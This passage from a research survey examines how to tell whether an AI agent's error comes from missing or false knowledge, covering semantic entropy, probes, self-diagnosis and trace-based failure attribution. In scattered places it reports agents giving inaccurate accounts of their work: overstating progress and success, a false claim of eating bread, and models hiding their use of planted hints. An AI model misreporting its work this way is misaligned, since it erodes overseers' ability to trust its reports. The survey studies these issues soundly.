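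In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also checked the labels by steering the model. They calculated the average difference between its activations for correct answers and for errors, then added that difference to the activations while the model was answering. Steering supplies no facts about the question, so it should help only when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors, so the labels seem to capture a real difference across many questions. For a single error, a successful correction would favor HK+ by about three to one, but a failed one would be almost no evidence either way, because steering also failed on most HK+ errors.

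### No answer and a false answer get the same label

HK− combines two of the three states, wrong knowledge and missing knowledge. An agent that wrongly answers "14 days" six times and one that makes up six different wrong numbers both score zero out of six. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge in *HACK* that a confident HK− error may come from memorized false information or from invention.

The test also requires the correct answer in advance. The shop can use it after a customer has complained and the shop has looked up its own policy, but a monitor can't use it on a live request whose answer nobody has checked. The test is also uninformative in many novel situations. Before the marketplace opened, its sellers had no return policies for the model to learn, so a low score on questions about them wouldn't help identify the cause of a failure.

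*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines similar classes by how a model answers different wordings of a question. If the model gets the original wording wrong but at least one other wording right, the error is a "semantic illusion". If it gets every wording wrong and never expresses uncertainty, the error is a "confabulation".

One right answer is weak evidence of knowledge, though. Suppose a model with no stored answer picks at random among 14, 30 and 60 days, and 30 is right. Over six new wordings, it has about a 91% chance (1 − (2/3)⁶) of saying 30 at least once. Its original error would then look like a failure to use stored knowledge. This would almost never happen under Simhi and colleagues' requirement of six right answers out of six.

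### Semantic entropy

A score of zero out of six ignores whether the wrong answers agree with one another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this agreement without needing the correct answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. A second language model makes these judgments.
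3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

Here x is the question, c runs over the groups, and P(c | x) is the probability of an answer in group c. The standard version calculates P(c | x) from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers and works about as well. It needs only the text of the answers, so an outsider can apply it to a commercial model.

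Suppose someone asks when the shop last changed its refund policy. If all ten answers give the same false date, they form one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If four answers give one date and three answers give each of two other dates, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09. The entropy is also 0 when all ten answers give the correct date, so it can be used to detect guessing but can't be used to distinguish a firmly learned truth from a firmly learned error.

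Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The grouping sometimes fails. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as guessing.

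They use "confabulation" for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that the answers change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* defines the term in nearly the opposite way, requiring a confabulation to persist through every wording. The 14-day failure is therefore a confabulation under only one of the two definitions.

Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not cover errors a model learned from false training data. As Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Their test still counted such mistakes as errors, so the AUROC of 0.79 depends partly on how common they were. The method's success suggests that many of the errors were guesses.

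Results are much worse on questions chosen to produce consistent mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones on average (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares an answer only with the model's other answers. A model may give the same answer every time because it was trained on a lot of relevant data, or because it was trained on very little and keeps repeating one response. The paper proposes a replacement score meant to tell these cases apart. It might identify a repeated guess, but a false rule that appeared often in training could still look well supported.

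The original method requires ten answers to every question. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes semantic entropy probes, an Oxford method that detects the same kind of uncertainty with less computation.

### When guesses become unanimous

The training that turns a raw text predictor, or *base model*, into an assistant makes it unsafe to infer missing knowledge from scattered answers, or false knowledge from unanimous wrong answers.

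Huang, Li and colleagues compared five base models with their assistant versions on about 22,000 factual questions in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026). They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average word probability of at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the assistants each made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times within each pair. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the questions that the assistants had confidently got wrong, 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged.

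Many of these errors were about obscure subjects, where the base models had spread their probability over several candidate answers. The assistants had apparently turned guesses into fixed answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on assistants, which is close to chance.

This conflicts with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found, because they also tested assistants. Huang and colleagues used mostly newer models and generated answers with less randomness, which makes repeated answers more alike. Either difference could explain part of the gap. Semantic entropy may still work on some assistants, but a developer should check it on the particular model before relying on it.

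For the question "How many days do customers have to return an item?", ten answers might look like this:

| What the model has stored | Ten answers | Right answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | "30" four times, "14" and "60" three times each | 4 | 1.09 |
| No answer, but later training fixed a guess | "14" ten times | 0 | 0 |
| A false answer | "14" ten times | 0 | 0 |
| The right answer, which it doesn't always apply | "30" ten times | 10 | 0 |

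The second and third rows are identical, so an investigator cannot tell them apart by repeating the question. An investigator with access to the base model could ask it the same question. If the base model also answered "14" every time, the false rule probably came from its training text. Scattered answers would be harder to interpret, because the assistant's later training could have either made it settle on one guess or taught it a false rule.

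### Signals of familiarity inside a model

Another way to separate these cases is to trace where an answer came from. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *unassociated* errors from *associated* ones. A model that has learned nothing about a person named Brenda Johnston may invent Portland as her birthplace, which is an unassociated error. A model that has often read about Barack Obama and Chicago may say that Obama was born there, which is an associated error.

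Researchers classified a model's errors by blocking the connections that carry information from the subject's name to the answer, then measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They labeled an error "associated" if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of Llama-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

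An associated error is similar to wrong knowledge but not the same. Obama does have a link with Chicago, and the mistake is to use it to answer a question about where he was born. The dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC ranges for two models:

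| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probes of internal activity | 0.81–0.93 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86–0.89 | 0.46–0.49 |

They conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether what it recalls is true. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a related signal for whether a model recognizes a person or thing. Changing that signal could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Like the detectors of unfamiliar inputs, a familiarity signal would probably miss the 14-day rule.

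However, these signals may be more useful after a failure than before it. Once a customer's complaint has shown that an answer is wrong, the investigator no longer needs to separate errors from correct answers. Of the two kinds of error, only associated errors resemble correct recall, so the signals should help tell them apart. Part of that separation results from how the errors were labeled, which relied on an internal measurement. The investigator would also need access to the model's internals, which a shop using a commercial model usually lacks.

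Some evidence suggests that probes can detect false beliefs. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes detected wrong answers about common misconceptions with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. This may be because models have read both the misconceptions and articles debunking them, and so retain some trace of the truth. A refund agent that had seen only the 14-day rule would have no such trace.

### More facts than awareness

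Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models have become more factual mostly by storing more facts, and much less by becoming better at recognizing which facts they lack. They conjecture that improving this recognition is inherently hard.

Their argument depends on the difference between *calibration* and *discrimination*. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence provides no discrimination because it is the same for right and wrong answers. In the studies they reviewed, AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold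 about 28%.

Yona and colleagues recommend that models keep answering but express their uncertainty. This would help with guesses if later training preserves the model's uncertainty. They concede that it would not help with errors the model makes with full confidence, which they call "honest mistakes" and which only better knowledge can fix. They also point out that a single confidence score is not enough, because a model may be uncertain when a question is ambiguous as well as when it lacks knowledge.

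Recent test results support the distinction between storing facts and recognizing gaps. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers a model gives by the number of questions it fails to answer correctly, including those it declines. In fall 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (October), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November).

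Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score was only 46. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly, or about 69% of those it didn't get right. The most accurate model was therefore far from the best at declining to answer when it didn't know. The Gemini models' low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing, but those rates don't measure how many correct answers the models withheld.

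These rates count learned errors as well as guesses, though they are often described as measures of guessing. If a model wrongly answers that the window is 14 days, the error raises its rate whether the model guessed that figure or had firmly learned it.

Training a model to decline also changes the mix of its remaining errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. If those rates applied to all its errors, the share that are associated would rise from 16% to about 43%. A wrong answer from a model that readily declines to answer is therefore more likely to reflect something it has learned.

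### From quiz questions to agents with tools

An agent that can look things up doesn't need to store every fact, but it does need to recognize when to look. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested whether a model's activations indicate when it needs a tool. They built 15 kinds of single-step task, which involved calculation, factual knowledge or following a procedure, and three kinds of multi-step task. They first had six models attempt the tasks without tools. If a model failed a task, they labeled that task as requiring a tool.

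They then trained a probe on 900 single-step tasks to predict that label from the model's activations just before it began to respond. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. It was also at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so the probe was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones. When the probe's output determined whether the models began by deciding to use a tool, they made 38% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7% in accuracy.

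This is good evidence that signals of missing ability carry over to agents. We can learn little from it about wrong knowledge, because the hard factual tasks concerned fictional people, invented events and made-up algorithms, so no model could have learned anything about them, true or false. *Structured but Silent* (2026) mentions other work in which internal activity signaled a risk of hallucination while a model was choosing a tool, but this finding doesn't show whether the risk came from missing or false knowledge either.

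Lookup tools may make false beliefs a larger share of an agent's errors. Suppose the refund agent can search the shop's policy. If it has no stored rule for gift cards and its uncertainty prompts a search, it will find the right answer. If it is wrongly certain that the refund window is 14 days, it may decline the request without searching. Yona and colleagues warn that an agent without a reliable sense of its own uncertainty can also misjudge whether to trust a search result that conflicts with what it has learned. To test this, researchers would need tasks where a model is confident in a false answer and a tool would return the true one.

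## Can an agent diagnose its own failure while it runs?

An agent that is certain of a false rule may never look up the true one, but it might still notice when an action has an unexpected result. In the oldest method of self-diagnosis, the agent predicts what an action will do, compares the prediction with what happens, forms hypotheses about any mismatch, and acts to test them. Cox and Ram's story-reading program used a version of this method. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the agent needs further tests to find out whether the situation is new or its knowledge is false.

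### From a failed prediction to a repair

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, describe an agent built around this method. It plays a game similar to Minecraft, in which it gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. It stores its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, including the conditions each action requires and the effects it should have. The agent works in four steps:

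1. It looks for a series of actions that should lead to the goal. If it finds none, it explores objects and places it hasn't examined.
2. Before each action, it checks that the required conditions hold. If they don't, it corrects its record of the world and plans again.
3. After each action, it compares the result with the predicted effects. If only some of them match, it rewrites its description of the action and plans again.
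4. If the action had no effect at all, it can repeat the action in case the failure was a fluke, look for a missing condition, or try related actions and objects. As a last resort, it learns a new method by trial and error.

For example, if the agent can no longer break trees with its bare hands, it may guess that it now needs a tool, because breaking other materials requires one.

Goel and colleagues tested the agent on 288 changes to the game, such as thieves that steal its materials and trees that rot. The developers had seen 216 of these changes in advance. Each change appeared in three series of 50 games, after 5 to 20 normal games. A detection counted as correct if the agent reported a change after it happened and raised no false alarm before it.

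| Version of the agent | Series with a correct detection | Goals achieved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules only | 83.3% | 64.4% |
| With a learned model of other characters' behavior | 86.1% | 64.0% |
| With trial-and-error learning | 84.7% | 66.6% |
| With both additions | 88.7% | 61.9% |

Each version went through the tests only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. The version with both additions was best at detecting changes but worst at crafting pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues think that its experiments changed how other characters behaved, and that it then flagged this behavior as new and stopped to investigate.

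The rules-only version also recovered less often from the kind of change it detected more often. It detected 92.2% of changes to the general environment, such as wind, but achieved its goal in 41.1% of those games. When familiar characters began to act differently, it detected 61.1% of the changes but achieved its goal 94.4% of the time.

In one test, the developers added birch trees that yielded no rubber. Trying an oak would have shown that only birches were affected, but the rules-only agent could not vary actions that involved two objects, so it often gave up. The trial-and-error version solved the problem without working out what was wrong. It learned to destroy every birch, leaving its planner only oaks to choose from.

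We can learn little from these results about whether the agent could recognize false knowledge, because the agent assumes that a failed prediction means its knowledge is incomplete. Goel and colleagues define a novelty as anything about the environment that the agent cannot derive from what it knows. Like DARPA's definition, this one would include the 14-day failure. The experiments could not test the agent's assumption, because the agent began with enough correct knowledge to predict every interaction in the normal game, so any real mismatch had to come from a change in the world.

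### A robot that tests its hypotheses

In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz describe a robot that runs tests to choose between possible explanations for a failure. It has a graph that links 8 checks, such as whether the camera can see the gripper, to 16 components and 10 possible faults. When a check fails, the robot traces the links to find which faults could have caused it. It then picks a test that involves about half of those faults, so that either result rules out about half. With ideal tests, it could narrow 10 faults to one in at most four steps.

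In one demonstration, something covered the robot's camera. The robot perceived obstacles everywhere and stopped. It held its gripper up to the camera and could not see it, so either the camera or the arm had failed. It then moved the gripper in front of its laser scanner, which detected it, so the arm was working. No test could distinguish a broken camera from a blocked one, but the robot could only fix a blocked one, so it swept its arm across the camera, cleared the obstruction and carried on.

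The robot also changed its settings to cope with a failed laser scanner and with simultaneous camera and wheel problems. When someone triggered its emergency stop, every test that required movement failed, and the robot called for help. These four demonstrations show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it finds the right fault.

Thierauf and Scheutz acknowledge that designers must list the possible faults and their remedies in advance. All ten faults on their list are broken or blocked parts or emergency stops. A robot with a false map would have to attribute its failure to one of these faults or rule them all out. A fault that nobody anticipated would also be missing from the list. Ruling out every listed fault would therefore suggest a problem outside the list, but would not show whether the cause was a new situation or false knowledge.

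### One surprise, two causes

The refund agent could use the same kind of test. Suppose the shop's payment software can report whether an order qualifies for a refund. The team that opened the marketplace added each seller's rules to this software but didn't tell the people who designed the agent. The agent has learned a 30-day window, so it predicts that a marketplace order on day 40 will not qualify, but the software reports that it does.

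This surprise could mean that the seller has its own policy, or that the shop's own window is longer than the agent has learned. It could also be a temporary software error. The agent can check further orders without paying anyone:

| Order to check | Result if the software made a temporary error | Result if the seller has its own policy | Result if the agent's 30-day rule is false |
|---|---|---|---|
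| The same order again | Doesn't qualify | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Ordinary order, day 40 | Doesn't qualify | Doesn't qualify | Qualifies |
| Ordinary order, day 10 | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |

Repeating the check would show whether the error was temporary. If it wasn't, an ordinary order on day 40 would distinguish between the other two explanations. The order on day 10 is just as familiar, but it can't test them because every explanation predicts the same result.

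The test works only if the agent suspects that the seller matters, which it can't do if the order record omits the seller. And if the ordinary order doesn't qualify, the agent learns that marketplace orders follow a different rule, but not whether its designers knew about that rule. They might have written it down but left it out of the training data, as with the gift-card order.

### Do language-model agents notice their own errors?

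Goel and colleagues' agent writes down its predictions and keeps each corrected rule. The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents do not update a predictive model as they interact with the world. These agents can still compare what they intended with what they observe, although in experiments they often do this badly.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by having them control a character in simulated homes. Each model attempted 100 tasks. In about half of the 800 runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the character drop an object. It gave no error message, but the next image and status report usually showed the problem. At each step, the model reported whether its last action had made progress, changed nothing or undone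 earlier progress, and how confident it was.

The models recognized real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed when earlier progress was lost. Late in a task, they overestimated how much of it they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Their confidence helped somewhat in identifying wrong reports about the last action, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.83 (0.5 is guessing).

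Agents do better when we count the errors they eventually fix. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using desktop software and websites. The agents fixed 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors without outside help. Half of the timed recoveries took no more than two steps on the desktop or three on the web. One agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed on the next step, and later reopened the airline's site to try again.

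However, an agent can fix an error without diagnosing it. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, annotators could not find a point at which the agent recognized its error. The agent carried on, and the problem went away. These agents used older models, and current ones may well do better. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

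Models also miss errors in their own output that they recognize in text from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in both settings and found that this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Prompting a model to continue with a word such as "But" or "However" made it more likely to correct itself. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the 64.5% figure comes from 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length before answering, so it may not apply to current agents.

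*Cross-Context Review* recommends having a model review its work in a separate session. This could also help diagnose the cause of an error. If a fresh session with the same model and information catches the error, the model probably had the right knowledge and didn't use it. If the fresh session misses the error, the knowledge may be false or absent, or the review may have been careless.

### What agents report about themselves

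Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their own chance of success before, during and after tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

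*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) asked a supervising agent how often a repeat of a data analysis would reach a more positive conclusion, then compared its estimates with actual repeats. The correlation between the two was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect but only 0.18 when they did not, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

Researchers have also tested whether models can report on their internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model about its mental state. Some answers were accurate, but it is unclear how the results apply under natural conditions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that how well a model detected these added concepts depended heavily on the prompt, and accuracy was 84.0% at best.

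*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a model's report of its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate and the state directly causes it. A model that infers the state from its own earlier text does not qualify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their internal states as mixed. It cites experiments in which models used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

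Even perfect introspection of this kind would not be enough to diagnose the failure. A refund agent might accurately report that it is applying a 14-day rule and still have no sign that the rule is false.

An agent's explanation can also be plainly wrong. Yang and colleagues asked one agent to find and eat some bread, but the simulator made it drop the bread. The agent reported progress with 88% confidence, explaining that its empty hand suggested it had finished eating. The bread was visible on the floor, and the agent's hunger level had not changed. Another agent ate an eggplant and wrote, "I infer bread was consumed." Yang and colleagues could check these explanations against the simulator's records, but investigators of real incidents, such as those in which Claude wrote that its surroundings were simulated, have no direct record of what the model believed.

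### Asking for help

An agent that cannot explain a problem can still ask a person. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when to ask. The researchers put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The gaps were missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements, and most became apparent only after the agent had started work. A simulated colleague would supply the missing information if the agent asked about the right gap.

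The table gives results for the database tasks. A model succeeded if it solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
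| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask.

The fall in success makes it look as if the models asked less often than they did, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. A model with a 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only 13% of the time. But the share of gaps the models resolved was also low, especially for the GPT models. These models date from early 2026 or before, and the skill seems trainable. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

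In one common pattern, the agent was confident in a wrong belief and showed no sign of having noticed a gap. The marketplace failure fits this pattern, since the agent fills a gap in its instructions with the 30-day rule. An agent with a false 14-day rule would also have no reason to ask.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied how confident models must be before they act without asking. The thresholds varied unpredictably, and those of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points. Models made nearly optimal decisions on simple yes-or-no predictions when they were given time to reason and told how serious each kind of mistake would be.

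### When false knowledge sets the expectation

All these methods depend on the agent's expectations, which come from the same knowledge that may be wrong. In the 14-day failure, the agent predicts that the shop's software will accept its refusal and close the request. The software does both, so nothing surprises the agent. An angry reply from the customer might not surprise it either, since people also complain about correct refusals.

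Programming offers a way to test this, because a model can write both a program and its tests. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared programs' scores on a benchmark's official tests with their scores on tests the same model had helped write. When the model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs scored up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When it generated random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, they scored at most 5% higher. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of inputs differed, but it suggests that the model's expected outputs hid more errors than its choice of inputs did. The programs still failed some of the model's own tests, so self-checking was of some use.

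Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested whether an existing mistake also influences later checks. They had five models write programs and kept faulty ones whose faults were fairly hard to catch. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

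Some of the problem therefore comes from the agent's recent work, and a fresh session could help with that. But even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models caught at most about 30% of faults even when given both a description of the correct behavior and inputs that would trigger the faults. They apparently had trouble working out the correct output.

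Yang and colleagues found a similar effect during tasks. After a false report of progress, models that kept the same forecast of the final outcome generally became more confident in it. When models changed their forecast, its accuracy fell by an average of 27.3 percentage points. One false belief can therefore distort the expectations an agent uses to judge its later actions.

### Evidence from outside the agent

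The usual reply is that an agent doesn't have to rely on its own expectations, because tools and the environment provide independent evidence. A program either runs or crashes, whatever its author expected. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works in tasks with reliable external feedback. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models generally became less confident of success after an explicit error message.

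But agents don't always use the evidence they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the agents' working environments. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On a set of everyday digital tasks, one model saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.54% of runs and called it in 0.53%.

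Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, so these figures probably overstate how often agents would ignore ordinary evidence. But the agents' setup also mattered, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the command-line tasks, one model used about 18% of the solutions it discovered, and 46% when it reasoned more. In a set of programming tasks, removing a file-editing tool roughly doubled how often agents used the solutions.

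The shop could require the refund agent to look up evidence before every refusal. A search of the written returns policy would expose the false 14-day rule, because the policy allows 30 days. For a marketplace order on day 40, though, the same search would appear to confirm the refusal. The agent's designers relied on that document, which doesn't cover sellers' own policies.

The payment software would expose both errors, because a different team added the sellers' rules. The buyer might also quote the seller's 60-day policy. That is independent evidence too, but the buyer stands to gain from the refund, so the agent would need to check the policy with the seller.

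## How well do outside observers find the cause in an agent's trace?

When an agent doesn't notice its own error, someone else has to find it in the trace. Researchers have mostly studied a narrow version of this job, in which a language model reads the trace of a failed task and names the step where the agent went wrong. On the standard benchmark, the best method now names the exact step about half the time. But knowing the step isn't enough to tell whether the agent met an unforeseen situation or relied on something false.

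### The decisive error

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define the *decisive error* as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Many of the systems under study divide a task among several agents, so observers also have to name the agent that took that step.

Suppose the refund agent reads a request (step 1), looks up the order (step 2), notes that the return window is 14 days (step 3), works out that the order is 20 days old (step 4) and declines (step 5). The customer sees only step 5, but the decisive error is step 3. In the marketplace failure, the decisive error is also step 3, where the agent notes that the window is 30 days. An observer who answered "step 3" for both traces would be scored correct on both without having distinguished the two failures.

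The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. It contains 184 failed traces in which people marked the decisive error. Automatically generated agent systems produced 126 of them, which average 9 steps, and hand-built systems produced the other 58, which average 29. The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a model to find the error:

- **All at once:** The model reads the whole trace and names a step.
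- **Step by step:** The model sees one more step at a time and judges whether that step is the mistake.
- **Binary search:** The model picks the half of the trace that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step is left.

Early models did badly. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the first two prompts on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o found the exact step in 15% to 17% of the short traces and 5% to 17% of the long ones.

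Newer models do much better with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, which found 43% to 52% of the errors in short traces and 25% to 39% in long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short traces and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. However, the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long traces, in which case each trace would count for 3.6 percentage points and the ranking of the models would mean little.

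Deng and colleagues compared the three prompts with their own method, DeFA, on three recent models. They also used 300 text traces from Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor whose creators inserted the errors. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 15–18% | 61–73% | 68–72% |
| Step by step | 22–27% | 59–61% | 66–72% |
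| Binary search | 32–38% | 61–65% | 64–70% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% | 76–80% |

The all-at-once prompt seldom finds the exact step but usually picks one close to it. Coming close is easy in a short trace, because a margin of three steps on either side can cover seven of the typical nine steps. Long traces remain hard for every method. On traces of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17% of the time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* lists this as an open problem.

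### Comparing runs, tracing dependencies and changing steps

An observer can get more evidence than a single reading of the trace provides, for example by running the same task several times and comparing the failures with the successes. Deng and colleagues describe a method of this type, FAMAS, which uses the variation across repeated runs to estimate how suspicious each part of a run is.

For example, suppose the shop runs one request 20 times and the agent gets it wrong 8 times. If the agent skipped the policy search in all 8 failures but in only 1 of the 12 successes, the skipped search is a likely cause. This comparison needs both failures and successes, but an agent that firmly holds a 14-day rule will refuse the day-20 request every time, and an agent that applies the shop's 30 days to every seller will refuse the marketplace request every time. Comparing runs is therefore most useful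 when an agent has the right knowledge but uses it inconsistently.

DeFA instead traces how later steps depend on earlier ones. A language model does most of the work, in four stages:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. Some links follow from the format of the trace, such as a tool request and its result. Others depend on meaning, such as a calculation that uses a number from a web page.
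2. It lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It follows the links backward to the source of each suspected error and forward to its effects, noting whether a later step corrected it.
4. It asks of each plausible culprit whether the agent could have done the right thing at that point, and whether this would have rescued the task.

In one trace, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. The table correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the agent at step 16 used the film below it and counted five shared films, not six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the cause, since the retrieved table had no error and the agent had misread it before the system gave its total.

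The links between errors and effects appear to matter a lot. When Deng and colleagues hid them from the final stage but kept the same list of candidate steps, accuracy fell from 53% to 40%. The list also limits accuracy, because it omitted the correct step in 17% of traces.

In its last stage, DeFA only reasons hypothetically about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Other methods actually change the run. DoVer hypothesizes which step caused the failure and tests this by intervening in the run. AgenTracer replays runs with changed steps, and also inserts errors into runs, to produce labeled examples for training a model that finds errors.

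A run that succeeds after an observer corrects step 3 is better evidence that step 3 mattered than a reader's opinion is, but it still doesn't explain why the agent got step 3 wrong. For example, correcting the number of days would rescue both refunds ("14 days" to "30 days" in one, "30 days" to "60 days" in the other). Anthropic's re-runs of its security incidents were more informative about causes because the investigators changed the evidence the model saw rather than its decision.

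### From a step to a category

Some methods also assign the error to a category. Bi and colleagues' AgentScope first turns each step into a structured record of its purpose, reasoning, action and result. It then checks the records for ten types of failure, with a separate question for each. To detect a mismatched action, for instance, a language model judges whether the tool the agent used fits the purpose the agent had just stated. Finally, AgentScope picks the failure that best explains the outcome.

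Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with a plain model judge that had the same list of categories, using 303 traces with inserted faults.

| Model | Method | Correct step | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain judge | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | AgentScope | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Plain judge | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | AgentScope | 31.4% | 45.9% |

The category scores may be somewhat inflated, because an answer counts as correct if any category listed in it is right. Giving the judge or AgentScope the solution to the agent's original task made little difference, so an observer can apparently know the correct answer and still not see where the agent went wrong.

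Two of the ten categories sound relevant to our question. "Insufficient context" means the model's input lacked essential information, and "wrong context" means the model used irrelevant, invalid or misleading information. The marketplace failure could count as insufficient context if the order record omitted the seller's policy. But neither category describes the 14-day failure, because the false number came from training rather than from the agent's input.

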